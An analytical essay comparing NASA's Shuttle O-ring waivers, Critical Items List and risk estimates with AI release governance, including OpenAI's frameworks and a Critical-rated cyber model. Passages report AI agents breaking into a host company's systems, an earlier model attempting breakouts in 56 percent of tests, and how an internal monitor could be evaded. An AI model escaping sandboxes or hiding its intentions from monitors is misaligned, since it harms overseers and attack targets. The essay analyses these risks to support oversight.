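# NASA Launch Waivers and Flight Readiness Reviews Compared with AI Release Decisions

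## Shuttle launches, AI releases and what makes a decision record auditable

Organisations that run dangerous technology accept some known risks that they have not removed. NASA, the US space agency, did this before every flight of the Space Shuttle, the crewed and mostly reusable spacecraft it flew from 1981 to 2011, and documented its decisions. Engineers listed the parts whose failure could kill the crew. Managers signed waivers, which are documented releases from a requirement that otherwise stays in force, and a chain of officials then certified each mission as ready. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar kind of decision when they release a model that might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. They also document their decisions, but in different types of documents and for different readers.

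A decision record is auditable if someone who took no part in the decision can work out from it who agreed, when, and with what argument. When the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident investigated the first Shuttle loss in 1986, it could establish these things about the decision to fly with a weak part. The same files show managers accepting, flight after flight, a kind of damage that nobody had expected when the Shuttle was designed. An auditable record does not ensure safety, and NASA lost two Shuttles and fourteen crew members despite its paperwork.

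### The booster joint

The weak part was a joint in the solid rocket boosters, the two rockets on either side of the Shuttle's external fuel tank that gave it most of its thrust for the first two minutes. The contractor Morton Thiokol made each booster's motor in Utah as four steel segments packed with propellant, which workers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida then stacked. Engineers call the three connections between the segments field joints because crews assembled them at the launch site, not in the factory. A separate nozzle joint connects the motor case to the nozzle at the bottom.

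At a field joint, the rim of the upper segment (the tang) slides down into a U-shaped channel on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch (7 mm) thick, run around the joint in grooves. The primary ring has to hold back the burning gas, and the secondary ring is a backup. A layer of heat-resistant putty shields them. The nozzle joint also has a primary and a secondary ring.

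The rings need gas pressure, as well as compression between the metal parts, to seal the joint. When the motor lights, gas pressure pushes the putty outward, the putty compresses the air in front of the primary ring, and the air forces the ring into the gap between tang and clevis. This has to happen very early, because the same pressure bends the tang and clevis apart, which engineers called joint rotation. The gap opened in a 1977 test in which engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the motor's pressure, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. The Commission later put the widening at up to 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary, nearly all of it within 0.6 seconds of ignition. A ring can keep a widening gap sealed only if it springs back quickly, and cold rubber springs back slowly. A compressed ring recovers its shape five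 times as readily at 75°F (24°C) as at 30°F (−1°C).

Recovered boosters showed two kinds of damage. In erosion, hot gas eats away part of a ring, often in a narrow jet through a hole in the putty. In blow-by, gas gets past a ring before the ring has sealed, and the ring may then burn away before it can seal. NASA's leak test probably made matters worse. After assembly, technicians pumped gas into the space between the two rings, and the pressure could blow holes in the putty. According to the Commission, one in seven flights had field-joint ring trouble when technicians tested at 50 pounds per square inch, and more than half did at 200. For the nozzle joint, the figure rose from about one in eight to seven in eight. The samples are small, but NASA and Thiokol witnesses agreed that they had understood the connection. They kept the higher pressure because the putty could mask a leaking ring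 at lower pressure.

### The two accidents

Challenger lifted off on mission 51-L on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. The night before, Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching with the booster joints' O-rings below 53°F (12°C), and their managers had overruled them. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the Commission estimated about 28°F (−2°C) at the coldest point of the right booster's lowest field joint. Smoke came out of that joint 0.678 seconds after ignition. A flame appeared there at about 58 seconds, and the leaking gas weakened or pierced the external tank. At about 73 seconds the vehicle broke up, killing the crew. The Commission concluded that the joint's seal had failed because of a faulty design that was too sensitive to temperature, dimensions, materials, reuse and the loads of flight. Every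 earlier launch below 61°F (16°C) had shown signs of heat or soot at a field-joint O-ring, compared with only four of 21 warmer launches. Cold was probably not the only cause, since other joints on Challenger were about as cold and as tightly fitted, and nobody could establish whether those had been damaged too.

Columbia launched on mission STS-107 on 16 January 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the Shuttle's loss to a piece of insulating foam that broke off the external tank 81.7 seconds into the flight and struck the front edge of the left wing. Staff found the strike on the launch film the next day, and the mission ran its planned 16 days without apparent trouble. As Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, air that was probably hotter than 5,000°F (2,800°C) entered the wing through the hole made by the foam and melted its aluminium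 structure from inside. The Shuttle broke up over Texas 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven crew members. The Board gave the organisational causes as much weight as the foam. These included an informal chain of command that had developed outside NASA's rules. The remedies the Board described included an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and any waivers to them.

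### Levels I to IV

NASA ran the Shuttle program in four tiers. These are the people and organisations that matter for the booster joint:

| Level | Body | In January 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| I | NASA headquarters, Washington | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator for Space Flight |
| II | Program office, Johnson Space Center, Texas | Arnold Aldrich, Shuttle program manager |
| III | Project offices at the NASA centers | Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager at Marshall Space Flight Center, Alabama |
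| IV | Contractors | Morton Thiokol, maker of the booster motors |

Approval passed up the management chain. Thiokol certified in writing that its motors were fit to fly, Mulloy's office endorsed the certificate, Aldrich's office gathered the endorsements from every part of the Shuttle, and Moore chaired the final readiness review about two weeks before launch. Booster problems were supposed to go up the same chain, from Mulloy to his superior Stanley Reinartz, then to Aldrich, then to Moore.

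Some important matters bypassed that route. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard of Thiokol's doubts before the launch but had no place in the launch chain, and he told the Commission that he had never reported to Aldrich. In 1985 Marshall arranged to buy new motor casings for tests of the joint and settled the budget directly with headquarters. Aldrich testified that if the spending had passed through his office, he would have known that something was going on. So the program's middle tier could miss a problem that people above and below it were discussing.

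### How developers release an AI model

A Shuttle launch happened at one moment, after a countdown, whereas an AI release usually stretches over weeks or months. The developer first trains the model, using large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Staff then start using it inside the company, for instance to write code. Selected outsiders, such as testers and business customers, may then get limited access. Finally, the developer releases the model to the public through an app, an interface for programmers, or weights that anyone can download. Developers differ in how sharply they separate these stages, and some models never leave the company.

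The risk of an AI model changes from stage to stage, so it is harder to say when the release decision took place than when NASA decided to launch. Someone can steal a model's weights once they exist. A model in staff use may already have access to the company's own systems, and after public launch anyone can look for a way around its safeguards. Nobody could shut down a solid rocket once it was burning, whereas a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

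A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it requires for which dangerous capabilities. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. Its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve developers with such a policy by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

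OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR compared, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers such things as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Some risk always remains after the safeguards are in place (residual risk), and a person or a committee has to judge whether it has been "sufficiently" minimized.

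Frameworks began as voluntary documents and have since gained some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define measurable risk tiers.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a particular model to report its evaluations, risks and safeguards. It gives the developer's account of how that model measured up to the requirements the framework sets in advance for any model. Cards usually come out on or close to launch day, which is convenient for the public, but readers cannot tell from the publication date what information the people who approved the release had, or when they had it.

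### Five questions to ask of a record

A few properties determine how useful a Shuttle waiver or a system card is to a later investigator. The records on the booster joint had some of these properties and lacked others.

1. **Did its authors write it before the decision?** Once people know how things turned out, they remember their reasons differently, and a later document may contain arguments that nobody made at the time. NASA reclassified the field joint as a part without a dependable backup in December 1982 and approved a waiver for it in March 1983, almost three years before Challenger's last flight.

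2. **Does it name the requirement that someone set aside?** If it does not, a reader cannot tell an exception from ordinary practice. The Commission could tie the joint's waiver to paragraph 2.8 of the program's requirements, under which such a system had to be able to suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully.

3. **Does it name who accepted the risk, and why?** A name gives investigators someone to question, and a written reason is something they can check against the data. L. Michael Weeks signed the joint's waiver for Level I, and the supporting entry argued that a single ring could do the job, as it had on the Titan III rocket. Even so, Glynn Lunney, who managed the program at the time, testified that he had expected two working rings in most cases, and the waiver contains no such assumption.

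4. **Did it reach the person who decided?** A careful document in the wrong office does nothing for a launch or a release. In 1985 Marshall placed a launch constraint on the Shuttle because of ring damage in a nozzle joint, meaning that the problem was serious enough to stop flights until someone resolved or lifted it; Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row before Challenger's, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew.

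5. **Can an outsider obtain it?** Otherwise the organisation that took the risk is also the only one able to review the decision. National Archives' *Records of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* lists 148 boxes of material that NASA and its contractors handed over, the booster joint's history included, with copies on microfilm that members of the public can order.

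Access of that kind came only after seven deaths and a presidential inquiry, but it allowed the sociologist Diane Vaughan to re-examine the launch decision. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the Commission's report had left her with the impression of calculating managers who broke the rules, and she expected to document misconduct. Instead, she found an organisation that followed its own decision procedure consistently and gradually came to regard O-ring damage as an acceptable risk because the Shuttle kept returning safely. She also concluded that the Commission had misunderstood the technical language NASA's managers used to explain themselves. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which drew on the same documents the Commission had used, appeared in 1996, ten years after the accident.

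## Hazard lists: the Shuttle's Critical Items List and AI risk registers

An organisation can knowingly accept a risk only if someone has identified it. NASA identified the Shuttle's risks with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers worked out how each component could fail and what the failure would do. Components whose failure would be dangerous went onto the Critical Items List (CIL), together with the reasons for flying them anyway. AI developers' risk registers instead list dangerous things that a model might be able to do.

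### From failure analysis to waiver

Engineers doing an FMEA always had to assume the most adverse conditions, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of its 1986 report. They then gave the component one of five ratings:

| Criticality | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Failure of the component costs life or vehicle |
| 1R | The component has a backup; failure of both could cost life or vehicle |
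| 2 | Failure of the component costs the mission |
| 2R | The component has a backup; failure of both could cost the mission |
| 3 | Everything else |

The ratings describe how bad a failure would be and leave out how likely it is.

The next step was to check the component against paragraph 2.8, the fail-safe rule that a subsystem had to survive one failure. The rule exempted the primary structure, pressure vessels and the thermal protection system, which the foam breached on Columbia. Any other component that did not meet the rule became a Criticality 1 item and needed a CIL entry and a waiver.

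The entry for the booster's field joint, dated 17 December 1982, is typical. The failure mode is leakage at the joint. The listed causes are the failure of both O-rings, or of the primary O-ring and the small seal on the leak-test port. The effect is the loss of mission, vehicle and crew, because hot gas would burn through the metal and probably burst the case. The entry then gives the retention rationale, the written argument for keeping the part. Managers at Levels II and I could approve a waiver based on this argument.

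### The O-ring entry, 1980 to 1983

NASA first listed the joint on 24 November 1980, less than five months before the first Shuttle flight, and rated it 1R. The "R" meant that NASA was counting on the secondary ring to seal if the primary failed. But the text of the entry contradicted this rating. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*, NASA wrote that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. By then joint rotation had loosened the secondary ring, and it was "not known" whether the ring would seal again if the primary failed. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager, told the Commission that, based on this wording, he would have called the joint Criticality 1.

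Some engineers at Marshall had held that view for years. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1979 he drafted a memo, signed by his colleague John Miller, warning that the secondary ring could come completely away from its sealing surface. Thiokol disputed the measurements. There was even disagreement about whether the joint needed a backup. In 1980 a NASA review committee noted, based on a telephone call, that the secondary ring was mainly there to test the first and that redundancy was not a requirement. George Hardy, a former manager of the booster project, testified that this idea was "totally foreign" to him.

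Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring stopped working as a backup after the joint rotated, and on 17 December they changed the rating to 1. Many of them still thought the joint had two working seals. Judson Lovingood of Marshall explained that the backup would be lost only if the parts fit together unusually badly and the motor was past roughly the first 170 milliseconds of ignition. Hardy and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, broadly agreed. An FMEA should assume the worst case, so the new rating was correct even if they were right about the typical joint. But the file doesn't include their reasoning, just as it doesn't include Lunney's, so no reader could have checked it.

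Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the case for flying with a single working ring on 1 December 1982. He cited the record of the Titan III rocket, leak tests, tests with pressurised water and firings of the motor on the ground. This evidence was weaker than it looked:

- **The Titan comparison.** On the Titan, tightly fitting insulation kept most of the pressure off the O-ring. The Shuttle had only putty in front of its rings. Its joint also had a longer tang, which bent more easily, and its suppliers glued the rings together from sections instead of moulding them in one piece.
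- **The water tests.** In the first of them, in 1977, engineers had discovered that the joint opened under pressure. In a later burst test one of the two O-rings failed and leaked.
- **The ground firings.** Those of July 1978 and April 1980 had shown more movement in the joint than Thiokol predicted.

McIntosh also reported that the joint had moved only 0.030 inches (0.8 mm) in a recent test, too little to unseat the secondary ring. If that was right, the joint should have kept its 1R rating. He later told the Commission he had hoped this data would restore it.

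The most important gap was temperature. The entry doesn't warn that its argument might fail on a cold day, because the people who assessed the backup in 1982 and 1983 looked at the geometry of the joint and not at how cold affected the rubber. In May 1980, the review committee had recommended that NASA's full-scale tests of the joint include firing motors with propellant at 40 to 90°F (4 to 32°C). NASA answered that its existing and scheduled tests were enough.

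L. Michael Weeks approved the waiver at headquarters on 28 March 1983, seven days before Shuttle flight STS-6. Staff had processed it outside the Program Requirements Control Board, the formal body for such changes, although board representatives signed it. Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who had helped review the waiver, said in interviews that NASA approved it so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied any connection and said he had relied on the committee's 1980 review. He also said that people in the program thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Yet the same committee had called the joint's testing inadequate for reliable operation in May 1980, before declaring itself satisfied that September.

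Some Thiokol staff later claimed they had never heard of the reclassification or the waiver, but the approval and distribution lists, which included Thiokol's operations manager at Marshall, indicated that the company had received copies and taken part.

### The old rating survives in the paperwork

After the rating changed in the CIL, most of the problem reports that Thiokol and Marshall produced about the field joint still listed it as 1R. So did a problem-tracking system run by contractors at Marshall, as late as 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, called this a "sheer quality escape", NASA's expression for a mistake that its checks should have caught. The Commission found that the error had probably led some managers to believe that the joint had a backup when it did not. Apparently nobody told Jesse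 Moore, who chaired the final readiness reviews, that the field joint had a worse rating than the nozzle joint.

Part of the trouble was that the booster's CIL was not linked to the documents people worked with. The CIL for the Orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew, had references to the program's test and maintenance requirements that a reader could trace in both directions, but the booster's CIL had no such references. The step-by-step instructions for technicians at Kennedy did not mark which components were critical.

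Problems found after flights could also be left out of tracking. After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found the deepest erosion ever seen on a primary O-ring in a recovered field joint. Marshall numbered other flight anomalies in its problem-tracking system, but in 1982 it did not assign a number to this one.

Confusion about the joint's rating continued after the Commission's investigation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in 2003 that the joint had been a Criticality 1 item and was "later demoted" to 1R. The Commission's evidence suggests something less deliberate, since the official rating stayed at 1 while most of the reports still listed the old rating of 1R. The Board could trace the engineers' growing worry about the booster through the files, but it found no comparable paper trail for foam, which NASA had come to treat as a maintenance problem.

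### Threat models, thresholds and tiers at OpenAI

AI developers start from the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a threat model for each area of concern. Each threat model describes how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm, or how the AI model could cause it by acting on its own. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, approves the threat models.

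OpenAI tracks capabilities in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A category qualifies only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that fail one of these tests can become "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. One research category is a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

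Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In self-improvement, a model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test for Critical is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months.

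To classify a model, OpenAI staff first run automated tests with pass marks they set in advance. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report, which the SAG uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a closer look. The testing is somewhat like NASA's worst-case rule, because OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, uses the best available tools, and treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. The decision still rests on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment".

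On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework uses three tiers instead of two thresholds. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the top two tiers match High and Critical almost word for word. The framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and adds tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade people who monitor its reasoning. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has not yet defined any tiers for harmful manipulation.

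Other developers' policies work in much the same way. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards are similar to those in Anthropic's policy. METR's comparison of policies, which also covers Google DeepMind, describes tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities, typically run during training and both before and after release.

### Astra meets the Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to use Critical, the top level of its scale, for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained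 the finding to reporters the same day.

OpenAI published a fair amount of its evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also found a way from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

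The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI took a narrower step with Astra, pausing only the activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continuing smaller-scale work. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

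It is hard to say whether this satisfied the rule, because the April 2025 framework does not define the Critical standard. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it was still promising the update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management before the final training run, partly because this makes the work less burdensome. OpenAI, however, already had the model while it was strengthening its controls.

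### Parts and capabilities

The two kinds of list look different mainly because a part such as an O-ring is dangerous when it fails, while a capability such as Astra's skill at breaking into computers is dangerous when it works. Engineers write a CIL entry by starting with one component and working forward to the harm, whereas developers set a capability threshold for a whole model by working backward from the harm. OpenAI assesses a model together with the way people get access to it, so an old assessment may no longer apply if the company lets customers retrain the model or releases the weights.

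OpenAI is more open than NASA was about the standard it sets in advance, since anyone can read its thresholds. It is less clear how much the public will learn about why OpenAI accepts the remaining risk. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". That requirement would have helped with the O-rings. The public may see less than OpenAI documents, however, because the Preparedness Framework promises to share the company's reasoning for major releases but allows it to shorten or redact that reasoning. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI states its belief that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and describes some tests, but does not list any conditions that would change its mind.

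The closest AI equivalent of a retention rationale is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as an organised argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases, but the debate about applying them to frontier AI is at an early stage.

One objection to borrowing NASA's method is that a model has no parts list. It has a huge number of weights, and engineers cannot look up what each one is for. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as a goal, and says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

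But the safeguards around a model do have parts. OpenAI already asks its staff for a Safeguards Report that matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, and gives their effectiveness and limitations and the residual risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups safeguards by stage, starting with sandboxes during research. Turning such a report into a critical items list would take little work. This works best for safeguards outside the model, such as a sandbox or a monitor. Developers train refusals and good behaviour into the same weights that hold the dangerous abilities, so they cannot remove these safeguards and test them separately.

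### A draft entry for one safeguard

The monitor OpenAI uses on Astra inside the company is a good candidate because OpenAI has described it in some detail. The draft below follows the Shuttle format, with a few added fields, and draws on OpenAI's two frameworks and its three posts about Astra from August and September 2026.

| Field | Draft entry | Do these documents supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators that examine suspicious cases | Yes |
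| Requirement | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm while a Critical model is in development | Yes, but without a pass mark |
| Failure modes | The monitor does not cover some activity; it misses an attack; staff dismiss a real alert or react too slowly | Partly |
| Failure effect | Astra attacks OpenAI's systems or someone else's, and nobody stops it in time | Yes, in general terms |
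| Criticality | 1R, provisionally | No |
| Test evidence | Share of attacks caught, and of false alarms | No |
| Retention rationale | Training makes attacks unlikely, isolation limits their reach, and the monitor catches what remains | In outline |
| Conditions that would void it | Astra can hide its intentions from the monitor | No; OpenAI says it documents such conditions |
| Approval | Name and date | No |

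The first failure mode has already occurred. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not apply this kind of monitoring to all training runs and other activities in which models used tools. It now requires the monitor whenever Astra uses tools, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Reaction time is also a concern. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. At worst, an attack could continue for about an hour after the monitor first detected it. The version for outside customers stops suspicious activity automatically.

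The test results that OpenAI gives mostly belong in other entries. In a simulated version of the hacking test from the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. This is evidence about Astra's behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would catch a model that did try. In another test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for Sol. About one in twelve requests still got through, so the model's refusals need a backup, and the entry for refusals would have to include evidence that the backup works.

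The provisional 1R is the most doubtful part of the draft. The rating depends on the monitor still working if Astra's training fails and the model misbehaves. At the booster joint, the same rotation that strained the primary O-ring also loosened the secondary. Astra's two safeguards could also fail together, because a model capable enough to carry out an attack may also be capable enough to hide it. OpenAI's second loss-of-control tier describes a model that can reliably evade this kind of monitoring, and the company's three posts do not give a loss-of-control tier for Astra. Under NASA's worst-case rule, the monitor would be Criticality 1 until someone showed that Astra could not evade it.

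## Risk ratings in words and failure probabilities in numbers

Before 1986 the Shuttle program relied mostly on criticality ratings, which don't account for how likely a failure is. Its rules treated two Criticality 1 parts alike, even if one might fail on one flight in ten and the other on one in a million.

Engineers cannot add up risk ratings given in words to get a vehicle's overall probability of failure. A vehicle with a long list of Criticality 1 parts may be fairly safe or very dangerous. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, give this as one reason NASA went so long without a sound estimate of the Shuttle's overall reliability. AI developers also tend to state their conclusions as capability tiers, or in words such as "low", rather than as probabilities.

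### Why NASA had so few numbers

NASA calculated risks in the 1960s for the Apollo Moon landings. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, by Harry Jones, recounts that one analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". The agency's administrator thought "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Six crews then landed on the Moon and came home, which made the estimate look foolish and suggested that careful engineering was enough. According to Boyer (2018), a NASA risk analyst, quantitative assessment was "off the table until post-Challenger".

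NASA had to put numbers on some risks because it planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium that an accident might scatter. The first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40. NASA instead "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The Air Force found "no quantitative justification at all" for those figures and thought the boosters' record suggested about 1 in 100. Johnson Space Center's analysis used 1 in 100,000.

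Jones says the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident was that NASA stopped doing the kind of risk analysis it had done for Apollo. That is probably too strong. NASA had a failure rate for boosters before the accident and replaced it with a more reassuring one, so more analysis might not have helped much.

### Feynman's appendix

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. The estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

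The record of earlier rockets was much worse than that. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure. NASA officials replied that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that crewed programs relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probability. Feynman asked why the managers' judgment was so far from the engineers'.

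The engineers also disagreed with each other. Rocketdyne, which made the Shuttle's main engines, had engineers who estimated the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his own rough estimate for problems that nobody had found yet. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that at least one new problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, which gives a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This is still a guess, but readers can see how he reached it and substitute their own assumptions.

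The loss of Challenger on the Shuttle program's 25th flight was an early test of the two overall estimates. If the chance of losing a Shuttle is *p* on every flight, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22 percent. With the figure of 1 in 100,000, it was about 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000. A loss by the 25th flight was therefore almost 900 times as likely on the engineers' figure.

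The Shuttle had two losses in 135 flights before it retired in 2011. The chance of two or more losses was about 39 percent under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight. Two accidents are too few to measure the risk precisely, but they are enough to rule out the managers' estimate, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the average risk per flight runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

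Feynman was just as critical of some numbers NASA did use. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, and in a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Before Challenger's last launch, officials called this "a safety factor of three". The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so Feynman compared the claim to calling a new bridge safe after one of its beams had cracked a third of the way through. NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice the predicted value.

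Sometimes the number depended on the definition of failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Defenders of the Shuttle's engines argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that standard no engine had failed.

### How probabilistic risk assessment works

After Challenger, NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment, a method that uses two kinds of diagram to combine estimates for a system's parts into an estimate for the whole.

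An event tree starts with a failure, such as foam breaking off the tank, and traces what could happen next. The foam may or may not hit the wing, the impact may or may not make a hole, and the crew may or may not find the hole in time to repair it or wait for rescue. Analysts give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in disaster.

A fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. At the booster joint, gas escapes if both the primary and secondary O-rings fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each ring fails on 1 flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both rings fail together on 1 flight in 10,000. But if the same cold stiffens both rings, the figure could be close to 1 in 100, and the backup adds almost no protection. Analysts call this a common-cause failure, and it is why the dispute over the joint's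 1R rating mattered so much.

The inputs are uncertain, so analysts give a range for each and use those ranges to calculate a range for the total. In the 2009 assessment, Hamlin and colleagues put the average chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others had contributed over the years, and a panel from outside NASA had reviewed the method.

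Unlike a list of Criticality 1 parts, the result shows how much each hazard adds to the total risk. Strikes by tiny meteoroids and orbital debris made up 31 percent of the total, at 1 in 277. The risk from launch debris, which had destroyed Columbia, had fallen from 1 in 250 in the previous version to 1 in 840. Half of that drop came from less foam coming off, and half from crews now being able to inspect and repair the Shuttle in orbit or be rescued. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how managers came to use the assessment in flight readiness reviews and for decisions during flights.

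Hamlin and colleagues point out that their estimate agrees well with the two losses in the first 129 flights. NASA built the model after both accidents and knew which dangers to include, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems. The assessment left out spacewalks, payloads and most work on the ground.

### What NASA later thought the early flights had risked

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the same model to earlier flights as they were designed at the time. Hamlin estimated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew and vehicle on the first flight, a figure Orr (2015) cites. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and then dropped in steps after the accidents.

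The risk could also rise. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam, and that the resulting debris strikes raised the total risk by about 80 percent.

| Estimate | Flights it covers | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
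| NASA managers, before Challenger | Any | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | Any | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA assessment of limited scope, 1998 | Flights at that time | 1 in 234 |
| NASA assessment, 2006 | Flights at that time | 1 in 67 |
| NASA assessment, 2009 | Flights at that time | 1 in 85 |
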